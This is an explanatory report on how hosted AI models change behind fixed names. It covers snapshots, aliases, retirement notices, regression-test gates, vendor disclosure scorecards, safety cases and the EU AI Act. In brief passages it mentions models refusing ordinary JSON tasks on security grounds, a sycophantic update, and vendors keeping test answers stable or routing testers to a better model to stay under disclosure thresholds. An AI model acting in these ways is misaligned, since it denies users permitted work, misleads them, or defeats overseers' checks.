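Operators can't always tell a snapshot from an alias by name, because vendors follow different conventions. Google says a "stable" name, such as gemini-3.5-flash, points to one specific model, but adds that stable models "usually don't change", which isn't a guarantee. A "latest" name, such as gemini-flash-latest, moves to each new release, which can be experimental, after two weeks' notice by email. Google Cloud, which sells the same models to businesses, lists gemini-2.0-flash as an automatically updated alias for gemini-2.0-flash-001. For the next generation, it lists gemini-2.5-flash as both the alias and the stable version.

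Anthropic used to put dates in its snapshot names and offer undated aliases for convenience. According to Abraham and Bucknall, an undated name from Claude 4.6 onwards is itself a fixed snapshot. But the same paper gives claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias, which shows how easy the conventions are to confuse. They found that all nine vendors they studied had some kind of versioned name, but only five documented a name that customers could pin, and only two published which snapshot each alias pointed to.

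### One name, eleven models

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, offered a model under the name deepseek-chat for more than two years. DeepSeek's *Change Log* records ten upgrades to the model over nineteen months, and one more before the name was due to be retired.

| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 |
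| 26 December 2024 | V3 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Flash |

One of these models lasted 150 days, but another, V3.1-Terminus, lasted only a week. An operator that spent two weeks testing it would have finished after DeepSeek had replaced it.

None of the changes was silent, even by Abraham and Bucknall's stricter test, because DeepSeek published a version and a date for each. But the log gives no other name under which customers could keep using the previous model. It also lists many improvements. In May 2024, for example, the share of replies in valid JSON (a format that programs can read) rose from 78% to 85% in DeepSeek's own tests. The log mentions no task at which a new version of deepseek-chat did worse, so an operator reading it would have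 known when the model changed but not which tasks it might have done worse at.

For one of these upgrades, the developer platform GitHub instead listed DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3-0324 as separate models, so its customers kept the old one until they changed the name in their code. But GitHub withdrew the older model on 11 April, only 18 days after DeepSeek's own switch (GitHub, 2025).

In April 2026, DeepSeek announced that it would retire the name deepseek-chat on 24 July. The replacements, deepseek-v4-flash and deepseek-v4-pro, had version numbers and looked more like snapshots. But on 31 July, DeepSeek put a retrained model behind deepseek-v4-flash, and two weeks later it did the same with deepseek-v4-pro. On 10 September, it retired V4 Flash and began sending requests for it to V4.1 Flash. A version number in a name protects an operator only if the vendor also promises not to change the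 model behind it.

### What can change under a pinned name

A pinned name is supposed to fix the weights, but most other parts of the system can still change. The server faults of 2025 made Claude Sonnet 4 worse without any change to its weights, so pinning would not have helped. Vendors can also revise a safety classifier, move a model to different chips or store its weights at a lower precision.

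Customers also have to trust the model name returned with each response, because the vendor supplies it. Abraham and Bucknall found no vendor that let outsiders check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind a response were the ones the vendor had evaluated.

The limited evidence suggests that pinned weights mostly remain unchanged at OpenAI, where Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring detected no changes. An operator might reasonably trust a dated OpenAI snapshot more than an open model served under its name by a host that publishes no version history.

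Even the settings an operator sends with each request can stop working. Many operators set a low temperature to make answers more consistent, though this doesn't keep a model snapshot in place. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company removed this setting and two others that control randomness from the API version dated 21 October 2026, so a request that includes any of them now returns an error. Under earlier API versions, only Claude 4.7 and later models and Claude Mythos Preview reject these settings, and only when the operator has changed the default. Operators that want a stable service therefore have to track the API version as well as the model.

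The hosting company Replicate offers the strongest version identification that Abraham and Bucknall found. It labels each version of a model with a content hash, a short string calculated from the files themselves. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so unlike an alias, it can't be moved to a different version. Replicate also keeps old versions available, so someone who recorded the hash during a test can request the same files later.

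A hash identifies a model's files, but a change of hardware can alter the answers from identical files, as it did at Parasail. A customer who can only send requests also has to trust that Replicate is running the files that match the hash. No other company in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offers anything equivalent, but Replicate's practice shows that vendors could identify models this way.

### How long a pin lasts

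Running an old model takes up chips that a vendor could use for a new one, which is the reason Anthropic gives for retiring models. The three largest Western vendors promise different amounts of warning before retiring one.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice for ordinary models | At least 6 months | At least 60 days | Advance notice, with no minimum given |
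| Notice for other models | At least 3 months for specialised variants and image models; perhaps 2 weeks for previews | The 60 days apply to all publicly released models | At least 2 weeks for previews |
| Dates published in advance | Shutdown date, once announced | Earliest possible date, usually a year after release | Earliest possible date, for some models |
| Ways of telling customers | Email, web page and a field in the API | Email and web page | Release notes and web page |

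OpenAI allows itself to give less notice when safety or compliance requires it. It also seems to have departed from its policy in October 2026, when it gave three months' notice for its remaining dated GPT-4o snapshots and for GPT-4.1, though its list of shutdowns doesn't include a reason. Customers using GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 got the full six months. Still, operators that had pinned GPT-4o in the API kept it much longer than ChatGPT users did, because OpenAI kept the model in the API when it removed it from ChatGPT in February.

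Anthropic's notice periods have become shorter. In January 2025, it gave customers six months to stop using Claude 2, and that June it gave slightly longer for Claude Opus 3. It has made six announcements since December 2025, each with 60 to 62 days' notice. Two months may be plenty for a small product, but a hospital or bank that needs several departments to approve a new model could easily need longer.

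Google's *Gemini deprecations* warns that the dates in its table are only the earliest on which a model might be retired. In June 2026, it listed 16 October for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In a later forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer reported that one Google page now gave 20 October and another gave no date. The customer asked whether one of the pages was wrong or the two services now had different retirement policies.

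Vendors differ in how they handle requests for a model after its last day. When Anthropic retires a model, requests for it return an error. The operator's product may stop working, but everyone knows that something has changed. Some vendors instead send the request to a newer model, as DeepSeek did with V4 Flash. A notice reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* announced that Google would do this with requests for Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash from 3 December 2026, and would charge the newer model's prices. The product keeps running, but the pin has become an alias, so an operator that missed the notice is in the same position as one that never pinned.

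Operators can guard against this with little effort. OpenAI's API returns the shutdown date of each model that has one, so a short program can check the dates daily and alert the right team. Anthropic lets customers export a list of the models each of their API keys uses. Both are more reliable than an email notice, which may go to an employee who has left.

### Retired models and research

Retiring a closed model also makes it harder for other scientists to check research that used it, because they can repeat the experiments only while the vendor keeps the model running. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users a few days' notice that it would withdraw its Codex models, which wrote computer code and had been used in many published studies. After researchers protested, OpenAI agreed to keep Codex available for research.

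The same problem now affects the study of GPT-4 by Chen and colleagues. Pinning made that study possible because the researchers could request the March and June 2023 versions side by side. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for the March version and 23 October 2026 for the June version. It remains unclear whether the June version could still have counted happy numbers with a differently worded prompt, and outsiders can no longer test this because both versions are gone from the standard API.

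Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term. It hopes to make old models available again at some point, but until then preservation helps only people inside the company.

### The same model at another host

An operator can sometimes keep a model for longer by moving to another company that serves it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired one of its Command R models in September 2025, and Bedrock kept it for another 11 months. In *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026* (2026), the data platform Snowflake gave customers until 28 April to stop using Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had retired from its own API in February.

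Anthropic states that Bedrock and one of Google's services set their own retirement dates for Claude, and it advises anyone on a cloud platform to check the dates there instead of waiting for an email. An operator on such a platform who follows only Anthropic's announcements could prepare for the wrong day. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, also has its own schedule and has warned that some models retire without a deprecation period.

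Switching hosts is also a change, because a host may add its own content filter, as Azure does. A firm that switches hosts to avoid an update should run the same tests it would run on a new model.

An operator can keep a model indefinitely only if its weights are open. After the hosting company Baseten withdrew its shared service for DeepSeek V3.1, it invited customers who wanted the old weights to ask about a dedicated deployment, according to its notice *Model Deprecation (DeepSeek v3.1, MiniMax m2.5)*. Those customers would probably pay more, since they would no longer be sharing the machines.

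### What it costs to stay

The contract firm has a strong reason to pin, because its reviewers have based their checks on the old model's errors. Staying on the old model also has disadvantages, and some get worse over time.

An operator that pins a version also keeps that version's weaknesses. A company that had pinned the March 2023 version of GPT-4 for its formatting would have kept a model that was much easier to jailbreak than the June version. An old model's training data also lacks recent events, such as a new law on notice periods.

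Pinning also makes the eventual move harder. A company that pinned GPT-4o in August 2024 and hasn't changed versions since has until 14 January 2027 to move, and OpenAI recommends a GPT-6 model as the replacement. The company will face more than two years of changes at once, with three months to find them. A competitor that moved every six months would have migrated more often, but each migration would have been smaller, and its staff would have had practice.

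Companies that fine-tuned a model are in a worse position, because OpenAI shuts down the fine-tuned version together with the original. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and existing customers can't start new training there after 6 January 2027. A company using a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini will therefore lose the option of training a replacement there eight days before its current model shuts down.

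A sensible policy for most operators would be to pin a version, start testing its successor soon after release, and switch when the tests support it. The old snapshot is most useful while both versions are available, because the operator can send them the same requests and compare the answers. OpenAI recommends doing this before switching. An operator that uses an alias can make the comparison only if it saved the old model's answers before the update.

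### Contracts, categories and gates

Programmers use regression tests to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. They rerun old cases and compare the results with the expected ones. This is harder with a language model, since the same prompt can produce different answers and several may be acceptable. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2024), Wanqin Ma, Chenyang Yang and Christian Kästner argued that operators need such tests for their prompts, along with version control. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Chishti, Oyinloye and Li cite the earlier paper's finding that silent updates often make existing prompts work less well, but think it left open how an operator should follow its advice.

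Their own proposal has three parts. The operator first writes a production contract, a list of measurable requirements for the model's behaviour. It then sorts its test prompts into categories according to what could go wrong, and scores each category separately. Finally, a compatibility gate compares the scores with the contract and holds back the new model for review if any category falls short. For a tool that writes server software, they suggest something like this:

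| Category | Test | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Code that uses a database | Run the code against test cases | More than 95% pass, plus certain mandatory tests |
| Output in JSON | Check the format | 100% valid |
| Security | Run a standard security audit | No violations |

The separate scores are the most useful part, because a gate on total errors would have approved the contract firm's new model, which made fewer errors overall. A separate gate on cancellation dates in amended contracts would probably have stopped it, but someone at the firm would have had to think of testing amended contracts before the new model got them wrong. Chishti and colleagues admit that they wrote their prompts around failures they expected, and that nobody yet knows how to tell whether a set of prompts covers enough.

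They tried the method on seven Claude models, from Claude Opus 3 to Opus 4.6, with 25 prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output. They ran each prompt three to five times by hand in Anthropic's web interface. Database and authentication code stayed fairly consistent across the models, while JSON tasks varied much more. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information, Sonnet 4 wrote one program in JavaScript instead of Python, and three models returned empty JSON because of security concerns. Any of these changes could break software built for the old output.

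The trial shows that a small team can use the method to find problems, but it is weak evidence for anything more. Chishti and colleagues call it exploratory, and the paper gives no pass rates. Some of the comparisons were between large and small models, which nobody would expect to behave alike. The web interface also doesn't reveal which snapshot is in use, and the vendor's own system prompt could have affected the results. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test the next. Chishti and colleagues think this suggests a silent change to the vendor's infrastructure, but their repeated runs on identical prompts also sometimes passed and sometimes failed, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

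### Where to set the threshold

Chishti and colleagues chose their thresholds by intuition and list calibrating them as an open problem. The problem is serious because a threshold that seems obvious can block a model that is no worse than the old one.

Suppose the old model passes 95% of an operator's tests in the long run, and the new model is exactly as good. The operator runs 100 independent tests and blocks the new model if it scores below 95. The average number of failures is 5, but the actual number varies by chance. The probability of 6 or more is

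1 − Σ C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100−k), summed from k = 0 to 5,

which is about 0.38. C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tests fail. The gate would therefore block an equally good model 38% of the time. If it required more than 95 passes, as the example from Chishti and colleagues does, a score of exactly 95 would fail too and the figure would rise to 56%.

Testing several categories makes this worse. With three independent categories, each with 100 tests and a threshold of 95, an equally good model would fail at least one category 77% of the time. Requiring 100% creates the same problem. A model that returns valid JSON 99.5% of the time has about a 39% chance of failing at least once in 100 tests.

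The operator could lower the threshold but would then miss more real declines. The table compares three gates for a model still at 95% and one that has fallen to 90%.

| Gate | Blocks the model at 95% | Blocks the model at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tests, block below 95 passes | 38% | 94% |
| 100 tests, block at 90 passes or fewer | 3% | 55% |
| 1,000 tests, block below 935 passes | Under 2% | Over 99% |

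With only 100 tests, the operator has to choose between frequent false alarms and a gate that lets through almost half of the worse models. Running more tests solves the problem but costs more, especially if people have to mark the answers. The extra tests also have to use different prompts. Running 25 prompts 40 times each gives 1,000 results, but a model that misunderstands one prompt may get it wrong all 40 times, so the results give little evidence of how the model handles other prompts.

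A cheaper approach is to test further only when a model fails the first gate. If the model scores below 95, the operator runs several hundred more cases in that category before deciding. The operator can also look at cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, since these negative flips may share a cause. Five failures that all involve amended contracts would deserve a closer look even if the total score had not changed, whereas five failures across different kinds of contract might be chance.

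An unsafe model can also pass a gate by chance. One that gets 3% of dates wrong has about a 5% chance of getting every date right in a 100-date test. When an error could cost a client another year's fees, the firm might want to test a larger sample or keep checking dates for the first few months.

A gate also works only if the operator can reject the new model. If the operator uses an alias, the new model is already answering customers by the time the tests run. Pinning a version lets the operator delay the change, but not refuse it once that version nears retirement. Chishti and colleagues suggest adapting the prompt, changing the work process or falling back on another model, then testing again.

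For the contract firm, changing the work process might be enough. If tests show that the new model misreads dates in amended contracts, the reviewers can check those dates as well as the prices they already check. If they catch every error they look for, the 30 wrong dates per thousand will no longer reach clients. But this works only if whoever runs the tests tells the reviewers what they found. If the software team just keeps a note that the model passed after review, the reviewers will go on approving dates without checking them.

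## What do vendors disclose about changes, and what must they disclose?

Operators can test only for changes they think to look for, so they depend heavily on what vendors publish. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine vendors on their disclosures, using 29 questions about model names, changelogs, retirement notices, safety evaluations and outside testing. The vendors were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21, and they averaged 16.4 out of 37 points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. Cohere scored 22, but two questions didn't apply to it because it has no chatbot, so it earned a slightly larger share of its available points than OpenAI did.

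| What the vendor provides | Vendors |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| Notes on changed behaviour in an existing model | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot used in the safety evaluation | 1 of 9, in part |
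| A way to match an API response to the evaluated system | 0 of 9 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular version | 0 of 9 |

Vendors reliably announce new models and prices but are much less likely to report changes in how an existing model behaves. The paper gives conflicting figures for how many vendors report such changes, with four in the text and three in the score beside it.

The totals are a rough guide. A vendor can earn up to three points on each question with a numerical answer, such as how many days' notice it gives before retiring a model, but would earn only one for letting outsiders match a response to an evaluation. One person scored the vendors, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the vendors independently. Meta's score is especially uncertain because its API was open only to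 some customers for part of the study.

The zeros in the table are more reliable, because the researchers searched documentation, archived pages and appendices for a counterexample whenever all nine vendors failed a question. A zero still means only that outsiders cannot see the information, and the vendor may have excellent records of its own.

Abraham and Bucknall also put four separate questions to seven companies that host models. Six scored three out of four and Fireworks AI scored two, so this part of the scorecard hardly distinguishes between them.

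### The model in the safety report and the model that answers

The zero for matching responses to evaluations is the scorecard's most important result. Most of these vendors publish long safety reports, but an outsider can't confirm that the model now in use is the one the report describes.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for systems called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Customers request models by names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't specify which dated snapshot produced the scores. If a researcher repeats one of the tests through the API and gets a worse result, the model may have changed since the evaluation, or she may have tested a different snapshot.

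Anthropic comes closest to closing this gap. It states in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that the evaluations were run on the final released snapshot, which customers can request by a fixed name. But some of the results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some with the safeguards removed. Taking the highest score is sensible for estimating how dangerous the model could be, but that score may not describe the model customers use.

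None of the seven vendors with a chatbot gives a precise name for the model snapshot behind it. Even when a vendor does give a precise name, outsiders have to trust that it matches the model they are using. A vendor could tie the name more closely to the model's files with a content hash, as Replicate does, but a hash of the weights would not cover the system prompt.

### What this does to a safety case

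A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence such as test results, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In Leveson's terms, it is a written process model, and it can go out of date just as a person's beliefs can.

Suppose a vendor's model can give dangerous help with biology, so the vendor adds a classifier that blocks 995 of 1,000 dangerous test requests. The vendor's safety case relies on that result and assumes that the public service uses the same classifier at the same setting. Later, an engineer loosens the classifier after complaints that it blocks harmless questions. It now blocks only 960 of the 1,000 requests, so the number getting through has risen from 5 to 40. The old test result is still accurate for the old setting, but it no longer supports the claim that the service is safe enough.

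The service might still be acceptable at the new setting, but nobody has argued that it is, and a reader of the safety case sees no sign that anyone needs to.

Identifying the weights isn't enough either. A safety case that identified only the weights would apply equally to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, although they have different classifiers and only Fable 5 is meant for the general public.

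An operator's safety case is more fragile than the vendor's. A hospital that builds an advice service on a commercial model may cite the vendor's safety report as part of its evidence, but it can't tell when that evidence stops applying. The vendor knows about the changes it makes on purpose but can miss accidental ones, as Anthropic did with the caching bug in Claude Code. A good safety case would therefore also need continuing tests of the live service. A regulator with the power to inspect the vendor's records could check much of this without public disclosure, but Abraham and Bucknall found that everyone else lacks a way to check.

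### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has rules about changes to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for recruitment, credit decisions and medical devices. These rules probably wouldn't cover the contract firm's summaries of supplier contracts. The duties fall mainly on the "provider", the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. An operator that has built a product on another company's model can be a provider.

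The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements for matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. Under *Article 3*, a later change is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The system must then go through a new assessment, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, which carries a notice that its text doesn't yet include this year's amendments.

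This is a duty to reassess the system, not to tell its users. For most of the uses on the Act's list, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body. Suppose the provider of a recruitment tool adds a line to the system prompt instructing the model to give more weight to recent experience. People returning from parental leave might then rank lower. If the edit affected compliance and the provider hadn't foreseen it in the original assessment, the provider would have to assess the tool again. Article 43 doesn't require the provider to tell the employer or the applicants, although the Act's separate transparency requirements might.

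The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification doesn't mention system prompts. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page lists a change of operating system or software architecture among the changes that may affect compliance. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, proposes a longer list that includes new training, reconfigured filters and "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities". He also considers a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model underneath a recruitment tool, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. Whether that is a substantial modification depends on what the original assessment anticipated. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question.

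The emphasis on foreseen changes gives providers a reason to write broad assessments. A provider that listed "updates to the system prompt" among its planned changes might hope to avoid reassessing any of them. The Act is stricter for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems are exempt from reassessment only if the provider determined them in advance and documented them, and Schnurr argues they must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. His paper comes from CERRE, a think tank that received support or input for this series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. He states the views are his own.

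Even a planned and documented change to one system can disrupt another that depends on it. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses software from four companies. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses A's estimate to set how bad their vital signs must get before it raises an alarm. The provider of A retrains it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update follows a declared plan, so it probably isn't a substantial modification.

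But if A now rates some patients as lower risk, C will wait longer to raise an alarm about them. Nobody has tested C with the new ratings. Each company may have followed the rules even though the hospital's staff rely on alarms that have changed.

None of these rules for high-risk systems applies yet. Under the Digital Omnibus, the amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by the relevant date will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An update could therefore bring an old system under the rules, so the provider has more reason to know when the underlying model has changed.

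### General-purpose models and chatbots

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required vendors of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date, including evaluation results, and to give it to the authorities on request. Vendors must also keep information up to date for companies that build these models into their own systems. The Commission has been able to fine them for breaches since 2 August 2026.

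These duties help operators more than users. They also concern the model, so they may not cover edits to the system prompt of the vendor's own chatbot. The rule on substantial modification doesn't fill the gap, because it depends on comparing a system with its original assessment, which Schnurr points out general-purpose systems usually lack. Since August 2026, people in the EU have had a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, but that right doesn't include being told when the system has changed.

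The Act also needs a rule for when a changed model counts as a new one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that not every modification or round of fine-tuning creates a new model. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models include an indicative threshold based on the amount of computing used. Abraham and Bucknall note that this threshold is meant mainly for fine-tuning. Editing a system prompt requires no training, so it could not reach such a threshold even if it greatly changed the model's answers.

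A threshold based on behaviour would avoid this problem. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, discusses measuring changes in a model's capabilities or in its answers to individual questions. Comparing individual answers resembles counting negative flips. It could detect that a model had become better at prices but worse at cancellation dates, if the test included such dates.

A Code of Practice gives vendors of general-purpose models more detail on how to comply. Abraham and Bucknall describe its measures for documenting models, monitoring them and reporting updates. But the code has less legal weight than a formal standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that companies are presumed to comply only if they follow harmonised standards. The Commission hasn't yet requested any for general-purpose models.

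### A consumer's right to notice

The clearest duty to tell ordinary users about changes comes from an older law that wasn't written for AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019). Article 19 covers digital services that a business supplies to a consumer over a period of time. National rules based on the directive have applied since 1 January 2022.

The business may change the service beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract, but only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it. The change must not cost the consumer anything extra, and the business must clearly inform the consumer of it.

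If the change makes the service worse for the consumer in more than a minor way, the business must also describe the change and its date reasonably far in advance, in a form the consumer can keep. The consumer can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of receiving this information or of the change, whichever is later. If a change took effect on 1 March and the consumer received the information on 10 April, the period would run until 10 May.

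An edit to a chatbot's system prompt could fall under these rules. Suppose a vendor saves money by telling its chatbot to keep every answer under 100 words. A subscriber who uses it to draft long reports would have a good argument that the change was more than minor. If an edit only repaired a fault, the vendor could argue that it was necessary to keep the service as promised.

Vendors find it harder to give advance notice when they don't know that a change is harmful, as with OpenAI's sycophantic update. The test in Article 19 is whether a change harms the consumer's use of the service, with no exception for a vendor that expected an improvement. In such cases, though, consumers get more use from the right to leave than from the right to be warned.

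Ending the contract is also a poor remedy for someone who wants the old model. A subscriber attached to GPT-4o could have used Article 19 to argue for the right to cancel, but not for the model's return. The Directive does give vendors a reason to keep old versions, since consumers lose the right to end the contract if they can keep the service unchanged at no extra cost. Keeping the unchanged service resembles pinning, but for consumers. The Directive doesn't help the contract firm, because the firm is a business.

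### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise updates to a device before they are made. When a manufacturer submits a device for review, it can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A change outside the plan needs a new review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

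Suppose a company sells an authorised AI tool for reading scans, and its plan covers retraining on new images but not edits to the instructions the model receives. The company would have to go back to the FDA before changing those instructions in a way that could affect diagnoses. The regulator knows from the plan what changes to expect, but the radiologist who uses the tool also needs to know when a planned change has been made. Most chatbots aren't medical devices and have no such plan.

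| Rule | Who must be told | Of what, and when | An unannounced edit to a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | An outside assessor in some cases; otherwise the provider reassesses itself | Unforeseen changes that affect compliance or purpose, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Requires a new assessment only if it meets that test |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Authorities on request, and companies that build on the model | Current documentation of the model, since August 2025 | Possibly not covered, especially in the vendor's own chatbot |
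| Digital Content Directive | Consumers | Changes beyond upkeep, with advance notice if the harm is more than minor | Breaks the rule if the edit goes beyond upkeep |
| FDA change plan | The FDA | Planned changes, before the manufacturer makes them | Needs a new review if it is outside the plan and could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |

### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall would replace the vague word "material" with three kinds of trigger, each leading to a different duty.

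| Trigger | What sets it off | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in what the model refuses, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, search, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | Record the change publicly within a fixed period |

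For Claude Code in spring 2026, the component trigger would have covered the lower effort setting (a change to the computing budget) and the length limits (a change to the system prompt), but not the caching bug. Only a drift test that included sessions left idle for an hour could have caught the bug.

The drift trigger would better fit the 2023 GPT-4 changes. One example of drift that Abraham and Bucknall give is a change in how well a model follows a required output format, and GPT-4's programs stopped running on LeetCode because of such a change. Their list of components omits hardware, so a component log based on it would not have recorded Parasail's move to another hardware provider, even though its model's answers changed.

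Abraham and Bucknall describe the proposal's numerical thresholds as illustrative and leave open which behaviours should count. Making these choices is much of the difficulty, because a low threshold produces constant notices and a high one misses changes that matter to particular operators.

#### Too many notices

A strict disclosure rule might require a notice for each of the 223 configuration fingerprints that one OpenAI model name returned in about two months. That would be nearly four notices a day, far more than the contract firm's staff would read.

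A log avoids most of this burden because nobody has to read every entry. Vendors could record each component change in a machine-readable changelog and email customers only when a change crosses a drift or capability threshold. The contract firm's software could rerun its old contracts whenever a relevant entry appeared. Only two of the nine vendors offer a machine-readable changelog.

Schnurr describes trials of a new version on some live users as common practice. The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear which category covers these trials. A public log could list each trial and its dates, but a user would also need a label on her own answers to know whether she was part of a trial.

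#### Staying under the threshold

If a test decides whether a vendor must disclose a change, the vendor has a reason to keep the model's answers to the test prompts stable, and could do so even while other behaviour drifted. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving trusted outsiders secret ones, though they admit that this would only reduce the problem. If the prompts change, the vendor would also have to keep the old model available to run it on the new ones.

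A vendor can also stay under a threshold without cheating on the test. Suppose the rule requires disclosure when a score falls by 5 points. Four updates that each lower the score by 3 points would lower it by 12 in total, and none would require a notice. Comparing each update with the last version whose results the vendor published, instead of with the previous update, would solve this. The second update would then count as a 6-point drop and require disclosure.

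#### Reasons for secrecy

Some changes are harder to disclose safely. Anthropic defended the hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5 partly by arguing that people can probe a visible safeguard until they get past it. The same concern applies to a log of classifier changes, depending on how much detail it includes. An entry such as "We changed the biology classifier on 6 August" helps an attacker far less than a list of the topics the classifier now blocks.

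The timing of a notice can matter more than its wording. If a vendor tightens a classifier on its own service a week before the cloud platforms do, a notice on the first day would direct attackers to the platforms still using the old one. To avoid this, the fixed reporting period could start on the day the last platform receives the change. The vendor could tell regulators at once and publish the entry later.

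Secrecy is harder to justify for other changes. Few attackers would benefit from learning that a model now reasons for less time or gives shorter answers, but customers would. OpenAI promised in 2025 to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT, which suggests that it saw no general security reason to keep updates secret.

### Permission to check

Disclosure rules are easier to trust if outsiders can test what vendors report, but contracts may prevent such tests. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine vendors as restricting benchmarking. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly. The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, restrict the use of their services to develop competing products, which a vendor could plausibly apply to benchmarking.

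In July 2025, Anthropic used one of the broader clauses, about competing products, to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Benchmarking was reportedly among Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. Chen, Gao, Chauvin and their colleagues all published measurements of commercial models, so such clauses haven't stopped this research altogether. They could still discourage researchers who can't afford a legal dispute or risk losing access.

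The six vendors with restrictive terms also tend to publish more, averaging 18.8 points on the scorecard against 11.7 for Meta, DeepSeek and AI21. Nine companies are too few to establish a pattern, but a vendor can score high on disclosure while limiting checks on what it discloses.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour to protect testers who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the vendor within a set period. The commercial condition could exclude a firm that tests a model to protect its own clients, even though such firms have the most direct reason to look for changes. The notice should come after the test, because a vendor that knew in advance could temporarily route the tester's requests to a better model.
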